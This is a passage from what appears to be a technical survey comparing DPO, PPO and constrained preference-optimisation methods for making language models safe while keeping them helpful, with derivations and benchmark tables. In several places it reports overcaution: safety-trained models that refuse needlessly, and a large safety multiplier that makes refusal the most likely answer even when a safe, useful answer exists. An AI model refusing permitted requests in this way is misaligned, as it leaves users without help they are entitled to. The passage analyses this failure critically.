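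This loss is zero whenever $\pi(y_2)$ is zero and $\pi(y_1)$ is not, no matter how the policy divides the probability between $y_1$ and $y_3$. A policy that gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore has the same loss as one that always gives $y_1$, even though nobody has judged $y_3$.

PPO can't produce that policy, because any probability on $y_3$ makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite, which outweighs any finite reward. PPO also computes the penalty on the policy's own samples, whereas DPO computes log-ratios only for answers in the preference dataset. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimisers that PPO excludes.

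The example depends on the reference probability of $y_3$ being exactly zero, which no ordinary language model gives to any text. Suppose the reward model scores the three answers 1, 0 and 10, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy then gives $y_3$ a probability of about 1% if its reference probability is one in a million, and 92% if it is one in a thousand. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value Xu and colleagues used for training, even the one-in-a-million answer would get nearly all the probability (though PPO might never sample it, in which case its high score would not affect training). The KL penalty protects against errors in the reward model only if the errors are small relative to $\beta$ and the wrongly scored answer is rare enough under the reference model.

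*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO would never reach the bad policy in this example. Each gradient step changes an answer's probability in proportion to its current value, so an answer that starts at zero stays there. The proof treats the scores of different answers as nearly independent, which is a strong simplification for a neural network. It also has little bearing on unseen answers that start above zero. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept unseen answers unlikely.

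Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) generalize the argument in *The Importance of Online Data*. They object that the three-answer example needs annotators who always agree and a reward estimate that can be arbitrarily wrong. They assume instead that true rewards are bounded and that the rewards implied by the DPO policy are accurate, on average, over the answers the reference model gives. Some policies that meet these conditions still put probability on an answer the reference model never gives, so their KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. The same is true of IPO, because its fixed target limits the margin between two stored answers but not the probability of a third.

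DPO and IPO therefore need what Song and colleagues call global coverage, which means that no possible policy makes any answer more than some fixed number of times as likely as the reference model does. Reinforcement learning needs this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because a reward model whose outputs stay between $-R'$ and $R'$ keeps the optimal policy within $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning could fail in the same way if the reward model were unbounded. This limit on divergence can also be very loose. Xu and colleagues clipped rewards at 20 and set $\beta$ to 0.1, which gives a limit of 400, while Song and colleagues measured divergences of only 45 and 69 for DPO models they had trained to summarise.

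Probability that moves outside the data can go to good answers. In simulations by Song and colleagues, when answers shared features that let DPO generalise, it correctly favoured the best answer even though that answer was missing from the data. Without shared features, DPO made unseen answers more likely on average, whatever their quality. The theory gives a reason to expect problems with DPO but can't predict how severe they will be in a safety-trained model.

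### The SafeRLHF experiment

Xu and colleagues began with Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on the general instructions in the Alpaca dataset. For some runs, they also fine-tuned it on the safe answers in SafeRLHF, which Dai and colleagues released, before preference training.

The 2024 test also included iterative DPO, which *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) helped introduce. The safety-tuned model generates new answers, a learned reward model chooses winners and losers, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The new policy then becomes the reference model for the next round.

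The released reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, which were not used in training, scored all the results. In the table, harmfulness is average cost, so lower is better, and helpfulness is average reward relative to a released Beaver model. The safety rate is the harmless ratio.

| Training | Starting model | Safety rate | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Alpaca | 41.6% | 1.50 | −2.62 |
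| DPO | Alpaca | 55.4% | −0.97 | −4.19 |
| DPO | Safety-tuned | 71.8% | −3.50 | −1.62 |
| DPO without unsafe-unsafe pairs | Safety-tuned | 80.8% | −4.88 | 2.46 |
| DPO on mixed pairs only | Safety-tuned | 95.8% | −6.82 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | Safety-tuned | 86.7% | −5.23 | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | Safety-tuned | 99.7% | −8.83 | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | Safety-tuned | 99.9% | −11.07 | −2.96 |
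| PPO | Alpaca | 99.5% | −12.08 | 1.69 |
| PPO | Safety-tuned | 99.6% | −12.33 | 4.47 |

When both methods started from the Alpaca model, DPO's safety rate was 44 percentage points lower than PPO's. Xu and colleagues attribute much of this gap to distribution shift, meaning that the answers in the preference data were unlike those the starting model would write. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers first raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points and PPO's by 0.1, which narrowed the gap to 28 points. Some of DPO's gain may have come from imitating safe answers, which teaches safety directly, rather than from reducing the shift. The helpfulness gap grew slightly, from 5.9 to 6.1.

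Training on fresh answers let iterative DPO match PPO on safety by the second round, but after four rounds it was still 7.4 points less helpful than PPO from the same starting model. The experiment doesn't establish why, but noisy labels are unlikely to be the whole reason, because iterative DPO also did badly at programming, where test cases give almost perfect labels. With a 34-billion-parameter model, iterative DPO solved 34.2% of introductory problems, compared with 38.6% for fine-tuning alone and 44.4% for PPO.

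Filtering the data also had a large effect. Dropping the pairs in which both answers are unsafe improved DPO on all three measures. Also dropping the pairs in which both are safe raised safety to 95.8%, but removed the comparisons from which the model learns helpfulness. Xu and colleagues list this last model as DPO in their final Llama 2 benchmark, so the reported safety gap between DPO (95.8%) and reinforcement learning (99.5%) understates how badly unfiltered DPO did.

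The full filter hurt PPO even more than DPO. Trained only on mixed pairs, PPO had a safety rate of 94.9%, a harmfulness of −4.51 and a helpfulness of −8.04, all worse than DPO's. Xu and colleagues found that this PPO model often refused to answer because its reward model had learned only about safety. PPO's sampling during training did not make up for labels that left out helpfulness.

PPO produced safe models even without a constraint. In a separate run on the older Llama 1, it reached a safety rate of 98.6%, compared with 89.6% for Beaver, and was slightly more helpful. Merged labels that put safety first may achieve much of what a cost limit does, at least on prompts like these.

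Two features of the test favour PPO. The reward and cost models that graded the answers learned from the same annotators as the reward model that PPO optimised, so they were not independent judges. Xu and colleagues also spent much of the paper improving PPO with larger batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model, while for DPO they kept the standard loss and tried several batch sizes. No outside judge scored the SafeRLHF models. On another dataset, HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO to PPO on 30. It preferred PPO to iterative DPO by 36 to 28. Human judges preferred PPO to DPO by 45 to 29 and to iterative DPO by 38 to 33. These leads are much smaller than the gaps in the table, and chance could explain either lead over iterative DPO.

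In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues had found the opposite under a different kind of shift. They took models trained to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. The two results are compatible because that test changed the prompts after training, while Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's loss to a mismatch between the stored answers and the model's own answers during training.

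### Who should write the answers

If mismatched answers hurt DPO, building pairs from the model's own answers might help. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this for safety on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on general and safety data, then ran DPO on 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts, changing only how they built the pairs. In the self-generated version, the model wrote several answers and a reward model picked the best and worst. Other versions drew the pairs from answers by six small models or by eleven models, including GPT-4o. A simpler version always used GPT-4o's answer as the winner and the model's own as the loser.

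The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful AdvBench requests on which GPT-4o gave the model's answer the worst possible score for harm.

| Model | Self-generated | Original human-labelled pairs | Six-model pool | Eleven-model pool | GPT-4o beats own answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 22 | 39 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 27 | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
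| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 25 | 17 | 5 | 52 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27 | 35 | 45 | 30 | 66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29 | 41 | 40 | 39 | 66 |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models, although some differences are small relative to the sampling error of up to 5 points. A second set of prompts gave similar results.

DPO did worst when the winning and losing answers in a pair came from different sources. When Wang and colleagues paired the human-chosen winners from SafeRLHF with the model's own answers as losers, the attack success rate averaged 57%. When they kept the original losers, it averaged 26%, even though neither answer then came from the model in training, so distance from the policy can't fully explain the poor results. A linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. Wang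 and colleagues infer that DPO learned to recognise the style of each source rather than what makes an answer safe. They tried matching the lengths of the answers, removing odd formatting and matching relevance to the prompt, but attack success stayed between 49% and 60%, compared with 51% without these controls.

The result may also have a simpler explanation. Making every outside answer the winner assumes that it is the safer one, so if the model had already refused properly, DPO would train it away from its own refusal. The versions in which a reward model chose both answers avoid this problem, and they show a smaller advantage for self-generated pairs, with an average attack success rate of 14%, against 22% for the eleven-model pool and 28% for the six-model pool. Even that ranking depends on the judge, since by a cruder measure based on stock refusal phrases, the eleven-model pool did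 at least as well as self-generated pairs on all six models. Wang and colleagues did not test over-refusal, and their checks of general ability used models trained on general prompts, so the safest models may also have become less useful.

Evidence from outside safety suggests that the best source of training answers depends on the starting model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training on a model's own answers with training on stored ones for general chat. After one round, Llama-3's win rate rose by 9.5 points with its own answers and 3.1 with stored ones. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 points with its own answers and 12.7 with stored ones. It did best when it trained on stored answers first and its own second. Phi-2 gained slightly from stored answers and got worse with its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first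 needs more varied answers than it can write, and benefits from its own only later.

Self-generated safety pairs also require the model to produce both good and bad answers. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a Mixtral model fine-tuned to reason about safety policies followed them so consistently that its best and worst samples barely differed, which left DPO little to learn from. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the opposite problem in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that tended strongly to comply with harmful requests. DPO on self-generated pairs separated preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly in training, but the answers the model wrote did not change. The report attributes this to the strength of that tendency and the small dataset.

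Developers have nevertheless adopted the approach. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes safety preference pairs made from the fine-tuned model's own answers, which another model scored from 1 to 5. The team kept a pair only if the winner scored above 3, the scores differed by at least 1, and neither answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. These filters address two of the problems above, unsafe winners and pairs with too little contrast.

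### Which remedies bring sampling back

Some of these remedies work entirely on stored data, while others need answers from the policy and a judge to label them.

| Remedy | New answers from the model | New labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tune on safe answers before DPO | None | None |
| Drop pairs with two unsafe answers | None | None |
| Reweight winner and loser in the loss | None | None |
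| Build self-generated pairs once | Before training | Once |
| Penalise drift on fresh answers (HyPO) | Throughout training | None |
| Iterative DPO | Before each round | Every round |

Ma and colleagues propose the reweighting method, Balanced-DPO, because the DPO loss is more sensitive to changes in the loser's probability once the policy makes the loser less likely than the winner. In that case, their loss gives more weight to the winner's log-ratio. On SafeRLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the safety rate from 68.2% to 86.2% and also improved helpfulness. They did not compare it with PPO in that experiment.

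HyPO, from Song and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs but measures the KL penalty on answers the policy generates during training. This restores PPO's constraint on answers outside the stored pairs, without a reward model or a critic. On a summarising task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44% to 50% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49, but it still trailed published PPO results. Song and colleagues did not test it on safety.

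DPO on self-generated pairs is a borderline case between supervised preference training and reinforcement learning. If the starting model writes all the answers before training, DPO is still a supervised preference loss, although preparing the data requires generation and a judge. Iterative DPO is closer to reinforcement learning because each round trains on answers from the latest policy. Unlike PPO, it needs no critic and doesn't have to generate answers before every update, but it must keep producing new pairs, so it takes more compute than DPO on a fixed dataset.

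In Xu and colleagues' experiment, no version of DPO trained only on stored pairs matched PPO. The safest version was safe 95.8% of the time but was 7.3 points less helpful than PPO trained from the same starting model. The most helpful version was safe only 80.8% of the time. All these versions used the standard DPO loss, which does not use the safety labels directly.

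## Keeping the constraint and replacing the reinforcement learning with DPO

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, but none of their DPO runs had a limit on harm, so the results do not show whether DPO does better with one. Four methods add this limit by keeping the expected-cost constraint and the multiplier $\lambda$ from Safe RLHF but training the policy with a DPO-style loss.

With the multiplier held fixed, the constraint becomes a penalty, and the policy only has to maximise the combined score $r-\lambda c$ without drifting far from the reference model. The algebra behind DPO then gives the best policy:

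$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

DPO could reach this policy if annotators had ranked the answers by $r-\lambda c$. But annotators rank helpfulness and harm separately, and combining the two rankings correctly requires $\lambda$, which nobody knows before training. Each method therefore needs a substitute for the missing combined ranking and a way to find $\lambda$. Li and colleagues divide such methods into those that update $\lambda$ along with the policy and those that try fixed values.

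### Three answers and five multipliers

Suppose a dangerous request has three possible answers, $\beta$ is 1 and the cost limit is 0.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full instructions | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| General information with a warning | 30% | 2 | −1 |
| Refusal | 20% | 0 | −2 |

The formula gives the best policy for each multiplier. The last column is the Bradley-Terry probability that the general answer is preferred to the instructions when $r-\lambda c$ is the reward.

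| $\lambda$ | Instructions | General answer | Refusal | Average cost | General answer beats instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81% | 18% | 2% | +1.40 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 46% | 7% | +0.34 | 62% |
| 0.64 | 36% | 54% | 9% | −0.01 | 72% |
| 1 | 15% | 68% | 17% | −0.71 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 36% | 64% | −1.64 | 99.97% |

At a multiplier of about 0.64, the average cost reaches the limit, but the best policy still gives the full instructions 36% of the time. This is an example of the safety compensation that Peng and colleagues described. A multiplier of 3 almost eliminates the instructions but makes refusal the most likely answer, although the general answer is also safe and more useful. Refusal becomes the most likely because the penalty favors lower costs even among safe answers.

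The preferred answer in a pair also depends on the multiplier. The general answer is preferred to the instructions once $\lambda$ passes 0.33, but a refusal is preferred to them only once it passes 0.75. So at the multiplier that meets the limit, correct labels would still usually rank the instructions above a refusal.

### C-DPO: relabel the pairs and train again

The most direct method, constrained DPO or C-DPO, comes from Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts with trained reward and cost models, which score every stored answer once. Each round then has four steps:

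1. Compute $r-\lambda c$ for both answers in every pair, and make the higher-scoring answer the winner.
2. Run DPO on the relabelled pairs.
3. Sample four answers from the new policy to each of 1,000 prompts, and average their costs.
4. Raise the multiplier if the average is above the limit, and lower it otherwise.

After 15 rounds, the algorithm returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the limit.

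The first step always labels the higher-scoring answer as the winner, but the proof that C-DPO reaches $\pi_\lambda$ requires labels drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the general answer should beat the instructions 62% of the time, whereas Liu and colleagues make it the winner every time. In the example, every multiplier between 0.33 and 0.75 therefore produces the same labels for all three pairs, and such one-sided labels have no finite Bradley-Terry fit. Over thousands of prompts, the winners change at different multipliers, so the labels in the full dataset still depend on $\lambda$. But the trained policy may not be the one in the formula, so the measurement in step 3 is important.

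The experiment started with Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on BeaverTails and used 15,000 BeaverTails pairs for DPO. The multiplier started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4. For the test, each model gave five answers to each of 2,000 prompts. The last column below roughly estimates the share of answers with positive cost from the reported means and standard deviations, assuming that costs are normally distributed.

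| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost | Estimated harmful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 | 70% |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 | 75% |
| Beaver-v1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| C-DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues choose the last model as the best because it has the highest reward of those that meet the limit of 0. But about half its answers were probably harmful, which is another case of safety compensation. Asked how to smuggle goods across a border, this model gave a plan for choosing a route and hiding the goods. Beaver-v1 also gave steps for smuggling, while the model trained at $\lambda = 1$ discussed licences and customs declarations.

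The comparison doesn't show that C-DPO beats Safe RLHF at equal safety. Beaver-v1, the Safe RLHF model, had the lowest average cost, and it started from an older base model with different fine-tuning. C-DPO was also trained on labels from the same reward and cost models that scored the test.

C-DPO ran on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor, while Dai and colleagues used eight 80-gigabyte processors. Part of the difference comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights and would also reduce the hardware PPO needs. C-DPO still needs both scoring models, and over 15 rounds it generates 60,000 answers just to update the multiplier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on scoring models gives up one of DPO's main advantages.

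### SACPO: train for helpfulness, then for safety

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid scoring models by splitting the exponential in the formula for $\pi_\lambda$:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\propto\;\pi_r(y\mid x)}\;e^{-\lambda c(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_r(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{-c(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\right)$$

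The first two factors are, up to normalisation, the policy $\pi_r$ that ordinary DPO reaches on helpfulness labels. The last expression has the same form as the DPO solution, but with $\pi_r$ as the reference model, $-c$ as the reward and $\beta/\lambda$ as the penalty coefficient. A second DPO run, on harmlessness labels, can therefore finish the job. With $y_s$ as the safer answer in a pair and $y_u$ as the less safe one, its loss is

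$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

In the three-answer example, the helpfulness run produces probabilities of 81%, 18% and 2%. The safety run with $\lambda = 0.64$ multiplies them by 0.28, 1.90 and 3.60. Normalising the results gives 36%, 54% and 9%, the same as in the table. The order of the runs shouldn't matter, because the two exponential factors can be multiplied in either order. The split works only for this form of KL penalty, since other measures of drift don't give an exponential solution.

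The resulting method is called stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation (SACPO). Because the training runs are separate, they can use different prompts and even different losses. Wachi and colleagues also tried KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a supervised loss that needs each answer to be labelled only as desirable or undesirable, rather than compared with another answer.

The derivation doesn't provide a way to find the multiplier, and SACPO never measures cost during training, so the developer trains several models with different values of $\beta/\lambda$ and picks one. Wachi and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and on the violation of the limit, but both contain a factor $\exp(2\Gamma/\beta)$, where $\Gamma$ combines the errors in the learned reward, the learned safety score and the multiplier. With $\beta = 0.1$, a combined error of 0.1 makes this factor about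 7, and a combined error of 0.5 makes it about 22,000. A poor guess of the multiplier could therefore make the bounds too loose to be useful.

Their tests used Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's. They measured safety on the 83 red-teaming prompts from the Safe RLHF study and helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts. In early trials with red-teaming prompts alone, GPT-4 had rated safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were. Using separate prompts reduces that bias and makes needless refusals count against helpfulness, but it does not replace a test of over-refusal, which Kim and colleagues later ran.

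Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety when the safety run used DPO, whether the helpfulness run used DPO or KTO. Safe RLHF's first model was trained under the same conditions, and its second and third were trained on more and better data. SACPO's training used neither GPT-4 nor these prompts, so this is better evidence than the C-DPO comparison. However, the samples are small, with standard errors of up to 4.4 percentage points for helpfulness and 5.5 for safety. Using KTO for the safety run gave much worse results, and Wachi and colleagues did not establish why. Reversing the order of two DPO runs usually gave similar models, but the results differed noticeably when $\beta/\lambda$ was 0.01.

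A variant, P-SACPO, reduces the number of training runs. It trains one helpful model, $\pi_r$, then retrains it for safety with a multiplier that is deliberately too high. Averaging the weights of the two models in different proportions gives intermediate models without further training. There is some reason to expect this to work. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities, with a share $q$ for the safe model, and normalising the result would give exactly the optimal policy for $q$ times the high multiplier. Averaging network weights only approximates this. In the tests, P-SACPO did better than averaging two models trained separately for helpfulness and safety.

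### Solving for the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues find the multiplier without training a policy for each candidate value. As in the derivation of DPO, the best value of the penalised objective is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the normaliser. Averaged over prompts, this gives the dual function:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

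Here $c$ is the cost measured from the limit. The slope of $D$ is minus the average cost of the policy $\pi_\lambda$, so $D$ falls while that policy is above the limit and rises once it is below. $D$ is lowest at the multiplier whose policy just meets the limit (or at zero, if the limit is already met without a penalty). In the example, $D$ is 2.52, 2.07, 2.04, 2.18 and 4.83 for the five multipliers in the table, and its lowest point is at $\lambda = 0.64$.

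Because the inner average is over answers from the fixed reference model, a developer can sample and score those answers once and try any number of multipliers on them. Each trial weights a prompt's answers by $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$, and the weighted average cost predicts how safe the trained policy would be. A sample is enough to estimate the normaliser here, because the only unknown is a single number.

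Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable result when the required improvement in safety was fairly large, but using fewer than about 100 answers per prompt tended to make the multiplier too high. A small sample may contain few very safe answers, so the multiplier must be larger to bring the weighted cost down.

Two training methods, MoCAN and PeCAN, use this calculation. MoCAN uses reward and cost models to find the multiplier $\lambda$, draws new labels at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for $r-\lambda c$, and runs DPO once. PeCAN replaces the reward and cost models with two DPO policies, one trained on helpfulness labels and the other on safety labels, and uses their log-ratios to the reference model as scores. A third DPO run produces the final policy.

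Like all rewards implied by DPO policies, PeCAN's scores have no meaningful zero. Its constraint therefore requires average safety to improve over the reference model by a set amount, rather than requiring average cost to stay below a fixed threshold. If the reference model is very harmful, a large improvement may still leave the model unsafe.

In tests on Alpaca-7B and PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, MoCAN models trained for eight different safety margins improved about as much as predicted. The same cost model made the predictions and scored the results, so the agreement shows that DPO came close to its target but doesn't test whether the target was right. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models with the starting model on the Safe RLHF safety prompts and on ordinary helpfulness prompts. Huang and colleagues report that MoCAN had the best trade-off between safety and helpfulness of the methods tested, which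 included ordinary DPO and the first Beaver model. PeCAN did slightly worse, which they attribute to inaccurate scores from the two preliminary policies.

They also argue that C-DPO is wasteful because it trains a policy for every multiplier update, when the update could be computed from stored samples. But their own guarantee assumes that the best policy under the true cost also meets the limit under the learned cost, which a developer can't easily check.

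### Primal-dual DPO

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, remove that assumption. Their method, PD-DPO, again starts with a policy $\pi_r$ that ordinary DPO has trained on helpfulness labels. They then solve the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ for the cost instead of the reward. With $\pi_r$ standing in for the reward, this gives

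$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Putting this cost into the Bradley-Terry model for harmlessness labels, and replacing $\pi_\lambda$ with the policy being trained, gives a loss that needs no cost model. Wei and colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive multiplier, this loss has the same optimal policies as fitting reward and cost models to the rankings and then maximising $r-\lambda c$ with a KL penalty.

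For the same $\pi_r$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the PD-DPO loss on a pair is exactly SACPO's safety loss, because the reference model cancels in the bracket, leaving $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_\lambda)$. The PD-DPO paper presents the two losses as different because Wachi and colleagues express the optimal policy in terms of the best multiplier, whereas PD-DPO allows any multiplier and can update it. PD-DPO's additions are a way to update the multiplier and an analysis of the resulting errors.

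The update estimates the current policy's average cost from stored answers with safety labels. It assumes that an answer with cost $c$ is labelled harmful with probability $\sigma(c)$, so the share of an answer's labels that are harmful gives an estimate of its cost. It then uses importance sampling, weighting each stored answer by $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. In the three-answer example, the policy at $\lambda = 0.64$ gives weights of 0.72, 1.82 and 0.47, which are too small to distort the estimate. Weights for whole texts can be much larger. A policy that raises the log-probability of one answer by 10 gives it a weight of about 22,000, and a few such answers can determine the whole estimate. The theory also assumes several independent labels per answer, because a single yes-or-no label implies an infinite cost, which the algorithm has to cap.

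The guarantee bounds both the lost reward and the violation of the limit. Some of the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, and some shrinks with more safety labels. The rest depends on how well the preference pairs cover the answers that the trained and optimal policies give. The bound's numerical value is of little use for language models, because the bound treats every prompt and answer as a separate case and grows with their number. It also applies to a mixture of the policies from all $K$ rounds, not to the last policy alone.

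In practice, Wei and colleagues train PD-DPO at a few fixed multipliers. An adaptive version starts from the model trained at $\lambda = 2$, updates the multiplier with 1,024 labelled answers, and takes less than an hour of extra training. They report that it outperformed the fixed-multiplier models.

PD-IPO adapts the approach to IPO. It keeps IPO's squared loss and its use of win probabilities instead of rewards, and it replaces the cost with the probability that an answer is more harmful than a typical answer from the reference model. Its constraint is relative, like PeCAN's. Two answers from the reference model are equally likely to be the more harmful one, so an average harm probability of 0.5 means no safety improvement over that model.

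The results below are for models based on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored by the first-round Beaver reward and cost models. Lower costs and higher rewards are better.

| Training | Llama cost | Llama reward | Qwen cost | Qwen reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| PeCAN | −0.5 | −5.0 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| SACPO | 0.2 | −1.4 | −6.8 | 2.3 |
| P-SACPO | 1.0 | −1.0 | −5.7 | 2.9 |
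| PD-DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | −5.6 | 3.6 | −5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, $\lambda = 2$ | −12.2 | 2.8 | −7.4 | 2.7 |
| PD-DPO, $\lambda = 3$ | −13.6 | 2.6 | −8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, $\lambda = 0.75$ | −16.1 | 6.2 | −17.1 | 3.2 |

On Qwen, SACPO and PD-DPO at $\lambda = 2$ are too close to tell apart, because the 95% margins are about 0.9 for cost and 0.5 for reward. On Llama, PD-DPO's average cost is about 12 points lower than SACPO's. The two methods share a loss, so this gap must come from something else, such as the multiplier, the quality of $\pi_r$ or the training settings, and is not evidence that PD-DPO has a better objective.

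PD-IPO's lead is harder to interpret. Its implementation samples two sets of answers per prompt from the reference model and compares them repeatedly to estimate the probabilities. The answers are therefore close to the policy's own, and the labels carry much more information than one comparison per pair would. Wang and colleagues found that self-generated pairs alone made DPO safer, so the squared loss may explain only part of PD-IPO's lead.

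Neither set of results includes Safe RLHF, which Wei and colleagues did not retrain on Llama or Qwen because of the compute required. They compared their methods with the third Beaver model only on Alpaca-7B, where they report a favourable trade-off between reward and cost.

### How much of the cost remains

All these methods drop PPO, its two critics and the step of generating new answers before every update. They still need separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and most of them bring back some other part of the Safe RLHF pipeline.

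| Method | Separate reward and cost models | Answers sampled to set the multiplier | Policy training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-DPO | Yes | 4,000 per round from the current policy | 15 |
| SACPO | No | None | One for helpfulness, then one per multiplier tried |
| P-SACPO | No | None | 2, then weight averaging |
| MoCAN | Yes | 128,000 from the reference model, once | 1 |
| PeCAN | No | A set from the reference model, once | 3 |
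| PD-DPO | No | None, but needs stored safety labels | One for helpfulness, then one per multiplier tried |
| PD-IPO | No, but needs a judge for repeated comparisons | Two sets per prompt from the reference model, once | One for preferences, then one per multiplier tried |

SACPO is the simplest, but the developer has to sample answers from each finished model and use a judge to check whether it meets a limit. MoCAN does its sampling at the start, where it is easy to run in parallel, and the samples can be reused for other limits. It generates about twice as many answers as C-DPO did in 15 rounds, so its saving is mainly in training.

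Methods that sample less from their own policy are less able to detect the problem that Xu and colleagues described, in which DPO moves probability to answers outside the data. C-DPO would detect those answers if they were harmful, because it scores answers sampled from the current policy. MoCAN, PeCAN and PD-DPO estimate cost from a fixed set of answers, so a harmful answer missing from that set has no effect on the multiplier. MoCAN's predicted safety closely matched its measured safety on Alpaca-7B, which suggests that this limitation did little damage there. Wei and colleagues found a related failure in simulations with 30 prompts and 10 possible answers to each. PD-DPO and PD-IPO failed to find the best safe answers when the stored data covered them poorly. Versions that collected new answers and labels during training reached higher rewards while meeting the limit, but Wei and colleagues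 have not yet tried them on a language model.

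## BFPO, one squared loss for both labels

C-DPO, SACPO and the other methods that combine DPO with a cost limit need a multiplier, and finding it takes extra training runs, samples or labels. Bi-factorial preference optimisation (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) has no limit or multiplier. It starts from IPO's squared loss, which pulls each pair's log-ratio margin towards a fixed target, and makes the target depend on whether each answer is safe. A single training run on stored pairs then uses both the helpfulness rankings and the safety labels.

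### Four kinds of pair, four targets

The targets rank safe answers above unsafe ones, and helpfulness raises the rank of a safe answer but lowers that of an unsafe one. For a question about taking heroin, the best answer advises against it and suggests professional help. A bare warning comes second, an answer that only names injection as the usual method comes third, and a detailed guide to buying the drug comes last.

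Let $y_1$ be the more helpful answer in a pair and $y_2$ the less helpful one, and let $S(y)$ be 1 if an answer is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. The loss is

$$L_{\text{BFPO}} = \left(h - \frac{t}{\beta}\right)^2, \qquad t = \tfrac{3}{2}S(y_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}S(y_2) - \alpha$$

Here $h$ is the margin of the more helpful answer over the less helpful one, so a negative target favours the less helpful answer. The constant $\alpha$ shifts all the targets. The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.01$ (the paper writes $\beta$ as $\tau$).

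| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | $t$ | Target margin, $t/\beta$ | Favoured answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 1 | 100 | The safe one |
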